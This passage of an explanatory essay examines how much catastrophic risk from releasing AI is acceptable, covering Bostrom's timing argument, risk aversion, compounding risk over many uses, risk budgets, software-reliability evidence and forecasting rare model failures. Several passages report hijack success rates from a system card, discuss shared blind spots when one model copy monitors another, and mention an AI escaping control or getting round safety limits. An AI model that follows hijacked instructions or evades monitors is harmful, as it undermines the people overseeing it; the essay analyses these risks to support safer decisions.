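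Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. When another critic made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but it doesn't justify the comparison, because a heart patient chooses for himself and his children live on if he dies in surgery.

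Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom can argue for rushing ahead and then, when someone objects, retreat to saying he only worked out the consequences of one moral view. Bostrom does say in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also gives practical reasons for caution about pauses, which might drive work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or become permanent. But he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without any such qualification, and a politician in a hurry is more likely to remember the analogy than to remember that the analysis considers only existing people.

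### Living longer without superintelligence

The argument for hurrying also depends on ordinary medicine not greatly extending people's lives. If medicine doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the threshold in the basic timing model would fall from 19% to 10%. If it raised life expectancy to 1,400 years by itself, the threshold would be zero, and the only reason left to release a superintelligence would be to make life better.

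Bostrom models a case in which death rates fall to that level as soon as the system is ready. On the schedule described earlier, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. A critic complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine is.

Bostrom replied that work on longevity has been slow. He thinks cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it. AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, and he counts this as another reason to pause as late as possible. He gave no number, so the critic's complaint stands. A reader who expects large medical advances within 20 years should accept much less risk than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

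### Is expected value the right rule for one gamble?

Binder's and Bostrom's models both rank the options by an average or a probability. People often defend expected value by saying that it gives the best results in the long run, but a gamble that could end humanity may have no long run. The orthodox theory, however, doesn't depend on repetition. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* describes it as the view that a rational person maximises expected utility, where utility measures how strongly that person prefers each outcome. Its defenders derive this rule from conditions for consistent preferences, which apply even to a single choice.

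Utility also doesn't have to rise in proportion to years of life. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the release, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the risk is still 21%.

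In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the philosopher Lara Buchak discusses an alternative to expected utility that allows for caution about the gamble itself. Her theory starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that each better outcome would bring, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility uses the chance itself as the weight, but a cautious person might use its square, so that a 50% chance counts as only 25%.

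*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, describes a choice between 30 units of value for certain and a 50% chance of 100 units. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 units. But when its probability is squared, the gamble is worth 25, so the cautious person takes the 30.

Squaring the chances in the same way makes only a moderate difference to Bostrom's simplest calculation. With 40 certain years of life without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate release falls from 97% to 83% if success would bring 1,400 years, and from 33% to 18% if it would bring only 60. To bring the 97% down to 1%, a person would have to raise each chance to roughly the 354th power instead of squaring it. That person would give up about 30% of a prize to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, and would struggle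 to justify everyday risks such as crossing a road. A threshold near 1% is much easier to defend by valuing future generations, or by doubting that success would bring 1,400 years, than by extreme caution about gambles.

Binder's threshold doesn't change under Buchak's theory. Binder's model has only two outcomes, survival and extinction, and even a very cautious person prefers the option with the better chance of survival. Caution matters when someone can choose a safe middle outcome, such as 40 more years of ordinary life. The model has no such outcome because it assumes that humanity eventually dies out if it never builds a superintelligence.

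Caution can favour extinction when some possible futures are worse. In *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, Pettigrew concludes that a sufficiently risk-averse donor who wants to do good should fund efforts to hasten human extinction. A long future could be very happy or very miserable, and a donor who gives enough extra weight to the worst case may prefer no future. A related criticism of Bostrom is that he compares long life, ordinary life and death but leaves out the possibility that a few powerful people use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

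*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even strong risk aversion wouldn't justify hastening extinction, because people could work directly on the dangers that might make the future miserable. It also argues that future people's attitudes to risk can't serve as an independent guide, because present decisions affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. A developer could at least ask people alive today how much risk they would accept. If it fears permanent servitude as well as extinction, it can use the time before release to make both less likely.

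## Setting the level when the risk is taken many times

People may use a released AI system billions of times, and each use can carry a small risk. A risk that is acceptable for one use can be far too high for all of them together.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each use has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, so that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through one use safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*)², and through *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

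1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each use carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 uses is 63%. This is less than 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, because although there is one catastrophe per 1,000 uses on average, some series of 1,000 uses have several and others have none. When the total risk is small, hardly any series has more than one, so multiplying the risk per use (*p*) by the number of uses (*n*) is accurate enough.

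To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 uses, the risk per use has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000), or about 1 in 100,000. The table gives the total risk for other combinations of risk per use and number of uses.

| Risk per use | 10 uses | 1,000 uses | 100,000 uses | 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
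| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A service that answers a billion requests a day would need to limit the risk of catastrophe to about 1 in 37 trillion per request to keep the total risk over a year within 1%. But most requests, such as those for recipes, couldn't lead to a catastrophe. If only one in a million could, the limit for each of those would be about 1 in 37 million.

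### Dividing a risk budget

A *risk budget* is the total probability of harm that a decision-maker will accept across all exposures. A regulator with a budget of 1% for ten models could allow each of them 0.1%. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, which is 0.996%. The error matters only when the risks are large. For example, the risks from seven pulls of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet, spun before each pull, add up to 7/6, or more than 100%, but the actual chance of dying is 72%.

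Splitting the risk budget equally between systems usually isn't the cheapest option. Suppose two systems share a budget of 1%, and each halving of the risk costs $100 million for the first and $300 million for the second. On the exponential cost curve, the cheapest split is in proportion to those costs, so the first system gets 0.25% and the second gets 0.75%. Compared with giving each 0.5%, this costs $100 million more for the first system and saves $175 million on the second. However, this split allows the most risk for the system that is hardest to make safe, which may be one that nobody should release.

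A risk budget with no end date is harder to divide. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 50% chance of catastrophe after 693 years, and the total keeps rising towards 100%. For humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely, the yearly risk must shrink fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

Catastrophe can eventually become almost certain even if the yearly risk falls towards zero, because the risk may fall too slowly. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 20%, and humanity has an 81% chance of surviving all of them. Now suppose the risk is 10% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These risks also fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance that a catastrophe has happened passes 50% after about 530 years and eventually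 approaches 100%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this condition to argue that faster technological progress may be safer in the long run. If the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, a society that moves faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. They point out that if the world were sent back to 1924, it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. But if advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

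Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument fits AI less well if most of the danger comes from releasing each new system. They accept that when every new technology is an experiment with its own fixed risk, speeding up only brings the experiments forward, while stopping could avoid some of them. They also assume in their basic model that safety measures speed up along with everything else. A company that builds more capable AI systems faster without speeding up its safety research doesn't meet that condition.

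### When copies fail together

The compounding formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one AI model have the same training, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals faces a 0.1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the hospitals use different systems that fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one hospital fails, but less than a one-in-a-million chance that ten or more do. If they all use copies of one model, and the copies fail either together or not at all, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, but a failure would hit all 1,000 hospitals at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

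If society could not recover from even one failure, it is better for the copies to fail together, because the chance of disaster is then 0.1% rather than 63%. If society can recover from one failure but not from a thousand at once, independent systems are safer. For example, when one hospital's system fails, its patients can go to another hospital that is still working.

Shared failures also weaken backups. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions independently, 0.01% get past both. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share, about 0.11% get past both, or 11 times as many. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It is probably high when a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another.

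Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, reports how often outsiders could hijack the model while it was operating a computer through the screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a separate coding test, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

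If the attempts had been independent, the chance of success would have reached 78.6% after about eight. It took far more attempts, probably because the model was easy to hijack in some situations and very hard in others. Applying the compounding formula to the single-attempt figure would therefore have predicted near-certain success within 200 attempts, while relying on the single-attempt figure alone would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than four.

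### One fix or a check every time

Repetition also changes how much safety is worth buying. In the earlier stopping rule, a developer facing one exposure should stop when the risk reaches 1/(*kL*), where *k* measures how quickly spending lowers the risk and *L* is the size of the loss. A fix that the developer pays for once, such as retraining the model, protects all *n* uses. The total cost is

*x* + *n* · *L* · *r*₀ · e^(−*kx*)

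and the best remaining risk per use falls to 1/(*knL*).

If the developer instead pays for a safeguard at every use, both the cost and the benefit grow in proportion to *n*, so *n* cancels out. The best remaining risk per use stays at 1/(*kL*), with *k* now measured per dollar spent on each use.

Suppose each failure does $10,000 of repairable damage. The developer can halve the failure rate either by retraining, which costs $1 million each time, or by adding an automatic check that costs one cent per request.

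| Requests | Retraining: best risk per request | Retraining: expected failures | Checking: best risk per request | Checking: expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 6,900 | 144 | 1 in 690,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 6.9 million | 144 | 1 in 690,000 | 1,443 |

With retraining, the best policy leaves 144 failures whether the model answers a million requests or a billion, while with checks the failures grow in proportion to use. Checks are the cheaper way to halve the failure rate below 100 million requests, and retraining is cheaper above that, so a developer that chose checks when it had few customers should reconsider as it grows.

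For terminal harm, the one-time fix leads to a stricter limit. If the risk per use is 1/(*knL*), the total over *n* uses is about 1/(*kL*), the same as for a single exposure. The developer that should stop at 0.014% for a trillion-dollar catastrophe has to keep the total risk over all uses within that 0.014%. For a million uses, that allows a risk of only about 1 in 7 billion per use.

### Errors that people can recover from

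When people can repair the damage, a steady rate of failure can be the right target. Google's book on running reliable services describes an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service may have in each quarter. If Google wants a service to answer 99.999% of requests, the budget is the remaining 0.001%. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of it.

While any budget remains, engineers can release new features. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability. Engineers who want to move fast therefore have a reason to care about failures, which delay their own releases. A team that never uses its budget is probably being too careful. If the limit delays too many releases, managers can loosen it, which is reasonable for an email service but defeats the purpose of a safety limit.

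An AI company could set an error budget for wrong answers or failed tasks. If the failures were independent, their number would be fairly predictable. A hospital that expects about 100 wrong answers in 10,000 consultations would usually see between 80 and 120, which is within 20% of the average. Over a million consultations, the number would usually be within 2% of the average. Each error also gives engineers something to study and fix.

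A limit on extinction risk has to apply to the total risk over time, because risk accumulates if the limit resets every quarter. If a regulator allowed a 1% risk of extinction each quarter, the cumulative risk would pass 50% in a little over 17 years.

### Samuelson's colleague

The American economist Paul Samuelson is a well-known critic of the belief that repeating a risk makes it safer. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept a series of 100 such bets.

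Over the series, the colleague would win $5,000 on average. He would lose money only if he called fewer than 34 tosses correctly, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson objected that the colleague was ignoring the size of his possible loss, which had grown from $100 to $10,000.

He also proved that the colleague was inconsistent if he would refuse a single toss no matter how much he had won or lost on earlier tosses. Suppose the colleague has finished 99 tosses and can choose whether to make the last one. He would refuse, so he must consider 100 tosses worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to no tosses at all.

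The proof is correct, but few people meet its condition. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) explains Matthew Rabin's finding that meeting the condition has absurd consequences if a person's caution depends only on total wealth. Someone who always turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 would also have to turn down an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $100. Samuelson warned that his theorem doesn't apply to people who would accept single tosses once they were richer. Many people would risk $100 after winning a few thousand, so the colleague may have been more sensible than Samuelson allowed.

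Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these bets have the same average gain as the original single bet, $50, but only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. He made the same point about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners become safer only if they also share the risk among more people.

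A developer can divide a recoverable risk by releasing an update to 1% of its users first. If the update is faulty, the developer withdraws it before it reaches the other 99%. This doesn't work for extinction, because a system that can kill everyone can do so even if only 1% of users have it.

### What people choose when a gamble repeats

Psychologists have found that many people reason as Samuelson's colleague did. In 1992 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky asked people about a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Only 45% would play it once, but most would accept a series of them. A person who plays five times loses money overall only by losing all five, which has a chance of about 3%.

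Some of the reluctance comes from how the choice is worded. When Ert and Erev asked people to choose between the same single gamble and a certain $0, 78% chose the gamble.

Repetition also seemed to remove the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to outcomes they are sure of. Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, argued that mistakes people make in a single choice don't necessarily occur when the choice repeats. In their experiments, more people passed up a near-certain prize for a riskier option with a higher average prize when they would play the gamble ten times instead of once.

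DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) found a weaker effect in a larger set of experiments, *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, which covered seven studies and 2,391 participants. One question offered a sure $60 or an 80% chance of $100, and some participants had to choose one option for 100 plays. Over 100 plays, the sure option pays $6,000 and the gamble averages $8,000, with about a one in a million chance of paying less than $6,000. On average, repetition reduced the certainty effect but didn't eliminate it. Prompts to think about the long run didn't reliably help.

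People judge a repeated risk better when they can see the possible totals. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia*, found that many people who turned down a series of gambles accepted it after seeing the odds of each total. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion*, confirmed in a large experiment that people take less investment risk when they consider each result separately.

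These experiments involved money that people could win back. In that setting, looking at risks one at a time makes people too cautious. For terminal harm it could easily make them too careless, because a committee that reviews one release at a time sees a 0.1% risk each time and never the total risk across releases. The remedy in both cases is to show decision-makers the results for the whole series.

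### The Kelly rule

In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much gamblers should risk when they can bet repeatedly. On an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning, the gambler should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of his money each time. With a 75% chance of winning, that is half his money.

*Kelly Bets On Civilization*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates the rule with someone who starts with $1,000 and can guess a coin toss correctly 75% of the time. Betting everything on every toss produces the highest average result, about $3.3 million after 20 tosses, but carries a 99.7% chance of losing everything. Someone who bets half each time and wins 15 of the 20 tosses, the expected number, ends up with about $13,700.

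In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander applies this to technology. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should have accepted the risk of one or two more Chernobyls to get cheap nuclear power. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything at once. If people try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, the benefits of the successes will outweigh the harm from the failures. If they try ten like AI with the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

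One objection is that the Kelly rule isn't a general theory of rational choice. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) notes that the formula implicitly assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Someone who cares only about the average amount of money should bet everything. Kelly's supporters can answer that, over a long enough series, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. Samuelson (1963) argues against choosing solely by which option is more likely to leave you richer. That rule would favour a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would take.

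Logarithmic utility also makes losing everything infinitely bad, so a strict Kelly bettor would never accept any chance of it. Applied to extinction, this is the zero-risk rule. Alexander doesn't go that far. He says that the first vaccination had some minuscule chance of creating a disease that killed everyone, and that a world that never tries to build AI is "pretty depressing". His conclusion depends on compounding, which holds whatever utility people assign to money.

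Critics of the essay also argue that AI research is a series of bets. Developers can build small systems, see how they behave, and continue only if the results are good, as a Kelly bettor would. This approach works well for harms that grow gradually with a system's ability. It is less reassuring if a system becomes dangerous only when it is capable enough to escape control, because good results with weaker systems would then be little evidence that it is safe. Another objection is that humanity can't avoid the gamble, since rivals may build AI anyway and nuclear war remains possible. That is a reason to compare the risk of release with the background risk, but it doesn't reduce a 50% risk.

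The figure of 1 in 1,024 also depends on taking ten separate gambles at even odds. Ten gambles with a 0.1% risk each carry a combined risk of only about 1%. If the first successful superintelligence ended the danger, as Binder's timing model assumes, there would be only one gamble.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people would ignore risks below a certain size. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He estimated that a healthy man of 56 had this chance of dying within the next day, a danger such men don't worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a version with a far lower cutoff. Such a rule keeps people from giving up everything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

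But risks below the cutoff can add up to a large one. If each use of a system has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, Buffon's rule allows a developer to ignore that chance every time. Over 100,000 uses, the chance of a catastrophe is more than 99%. Risks can also add up across companies: if 1,000 companies each take one such risk, each can call its own risk negligible, although the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is nearly 5%.

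Lowering the cutoff for acceptable risk per use only increases the number of uses before harm becomes likely. With a cutoff of one in a billion, a service that handles 10 billion requests a day could still cause harm on its first day.

Applying the cutoff to the total risk avoids this problem but requires a decision about what to count. A developer could add up the risk per day, per model or over the company's lifetime, and the total might fall below the cutoff by one method and above it by another. The developer could also restart the count after each safe year, reasoning that past risks are over and the next year's risk is negligible. Past risks are indeed over, but a developer that reasons this way every year will never take account of the total. A fixed risk budget is better because the decision-maker sets the period and the total in advance. Anyone who just wants to save effort can still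 ignore a risk that is trivial even when multiplied by the number of times people will take it.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending appeared earlier, has also worked out how long to use a technology with a constant yearly risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he weighs that risk against faster economic growth. The examples in the 2023 working-paper version assume that AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year and kills everyone with a probability δ each year. Society should keep using the AI as long as

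δ · *v*(*c*) < *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American, from a value of $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000.

With a risk of 1% a year, the first year is worthwhile because it costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption, so *v* rises, and they should stop taking the risk when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. When γ is higher, total satisfaction approaches a ceiling.

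| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the first year brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so society should stop immediately whatever the value of γ. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are made up, and the results depend heavily on them. A developer that couldn't tell whether its yearly risk was 1% or 2% wouldn't know whether to run its system for 40 years or not at all.

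Jones finds an important exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI also lowers death rates, people may accept much larger risks, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom's argument for an early release relies on the same kind of benefit.

The model also assumes that people can stop using the AI, keep the wealth and face no further danger. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If other dangerous technologies already exist, further progress may help control them, so stopping can raise the total risk. Stopping may also be impossible if a rival keeps going or the AI has already escaped control. In that case, the decision to start has to account for the whole risk, because people can't limit it by stopping later.

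### What one reduction is worth if the danger continues

If the risk of extinction stays high, removing it in one period achieves less than it seems to, because a later disaster may destroy what was saved. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this argument in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Humanity's expected future is then worth

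*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, this is four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is nearly 1,000.

Suppose people cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If a century of human life is worth *v*, surviving this one is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. Multiplying the two gives *f* × *v*, so *r* cancels out. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth one century. That is an enormous benefit, but much less than the value of a future that lasts millions of years.

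*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this to Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity could survive for another billion years. The risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Estimates for this century are often 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's reduction in total risk looks tiny, but it requires a huge reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today can't bring about most of that reduction.

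The conclusion changes if the present danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five, and cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts that the evidence supports it.

The main dispute is about AI. In the online discussion of a summary by Riley Harris, a reader complained that Thorstad had discussed advanced AI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason many people expect the danger to be temporary. Another reader replied that one paper can't settle everything, but later agreed that the subject deserved more than a footnote. The complaint is fair, because a superintelligence that worked as intended might remove most other dangers. But if each new generation of AI brought another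 risk of similar size, the future would be much closer to Thorstad's simple model.

Safety work is also worth more if its effects last. In the simple model with a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if the cut applies only to this century, and more than half a century if it applies to every century. A 90% cut in every century is worth 45 centuries. A developer that expects the danger to continue should therefore favour safety methods that also work on later systems over fixes that protect only the current one.

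## Showing that the risk is below the threshold

A developer that has chosen a threshold and paid for the safety work still has to show that its system meets the threshold. This evidence gets more expensive as the threshold gets stricter, and it can cost more than the safety work itself.

### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a run of trials in which nothing goes wrong. As with repeated uses of a system, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the probability of failure in each. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out any risk that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest risk left is the one at which

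(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it with an invented price of $100 a trial.

| Risk to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | $30,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30 million |
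| Above 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $30 billion |

Each time the developer halves the risk, it needs twice as many trials to demonstrate the new level. The cost of evidence therefore follows the power-law curve, even if the cost of the safety work follows the cheaper exponential one. Suppose each halving costs $100 million. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 330,000 also costs $100 million, and below that level, demonstrating each halving costs more than achieving it. The developer can't reuse old trials, because each change to the model could have introduced a new fault.

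A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the developer would need about 4,700 trials to support a risk of 0.1%. A clean run never supports a risk of zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) suggests that regulators who want to be cautious use the upper end of the range the data allow, which is 3/*n* for a clean run.

The 95% means that a system whose true risk is above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

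### Flight software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy of such a system would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

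Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't make the estimate practical. Butler and Finelli had data on six programs whose failure rates fell steeply as programmers removed bugs. If those trends continued, finding the last bug that mattered would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Butler and Finelli did find that, in theory, testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

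Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how much confidence a test without failures should give. On their assumptions, if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no other evidence should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. For even odds of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must be nearly convinced that the program is reliable before the test begins.

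Aviation therefore relies on more than testing. The certification guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The guidelines instead specify working practices and documentation. Engineers can also change proven designs in small steps, keep critical functions simple and separate, and add independent monitors. Airliners' excellent safety record suggests that this combined approach works, but that evidence did not exist when the first computer-controlled aircraft entered service.

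Under British nuclear regulators' guidelines from the early 1990s, a plant's safety analysis could never assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have another safety system. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI model to choose drug doses could fit the pump with a mechanical limit that prevents a fatal dose. The hospital would then need much less evidence about the model. This works only if the model can't get round the limit, which nobody could assume of a superintelligence.

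Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They said they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the money available. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt became whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct. They also said practitioners had drawn opposite lessons from the problem. Some rejected numerical claims as an invitation to self-delusion, while others said the existing rules were right not to require a number that nobody could prove.

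However, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that a company which only follows a standard instead of measuring reliability may miss chances to reduce the risk. An AI developer can run millions of automated trials, so it should be able to support a figure like 1 in 100,000 for many ordinary failures.

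### When the argument is wrong

A developer can avoid the cost of trials by arguing from theory that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the risk only on the condition that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*)

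Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were wrong. The possibility of error then contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall risk. The one-in-a-billion estimate adds almost nothing to that, so the overall risk is about 10,000 times what the analysis gave.

A lower estimate of the risk wouldn't change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With that number in the example above, the answer is still 1 in 100,000.

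A 1 in 1,000 chance of error in a risk analysis is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them. These figures are rough stand-ins for the error rate in risk analysis, which nobody has measured. To estimate that rate for a particular analysis, Ord and colleagues recommend looking separately for mistakes in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation mistake, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

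If an analysis estimates a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it will nearly always mean that the true risk is higher, because the true risk can't be much lower. A mistake might just as easily mean that the risk is lower when the estimate is moderate.

A second, independent argument greatly lowers the risk estimate. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. The physicists who assessed colliders had two such arguments, one from theory and one from the survival of the Moon. Two analyses of an AI model that rely on the same tests aren't independent, because one bad test would invalidate both.

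A team's confidence in its own results also affects the total risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so they need a formal way to treat their confidence in it. Suppose a safety team is 95% sure that the risk is below a threshold of 0.1%. If catastrophe were certain whenever the team was mistaken, the total risk could be 5.1%, almost all of it from the 5% chance that the team is wrong. Even if the risk were only 1% in those cases, the total could be nearly 0.15%, which is still above the threshold.

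### Estimating rare AI failures before they happen

Language models have one advantage over flight software. Their answers involve chance, so researchers can measure how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. For each query in the test, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger number of queries. On this curve, the logarithm of the highest probability moves a constant fraction closer to zero each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

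Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Tests on these queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. The base-10 logarithm of the worst query's chance has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about −1.8 at 100,000 queries, which means the worst of them has a chance of about 1 in 60.

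When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of this kind, their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

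A developer with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 could use such a forecast if it came out at 1 in a million, but not if it came out at 1 in 2,000. The forecast is also reliable only if the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their approach after each failure. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would need a forecast covering a million times as many queries as a test of 1,000.

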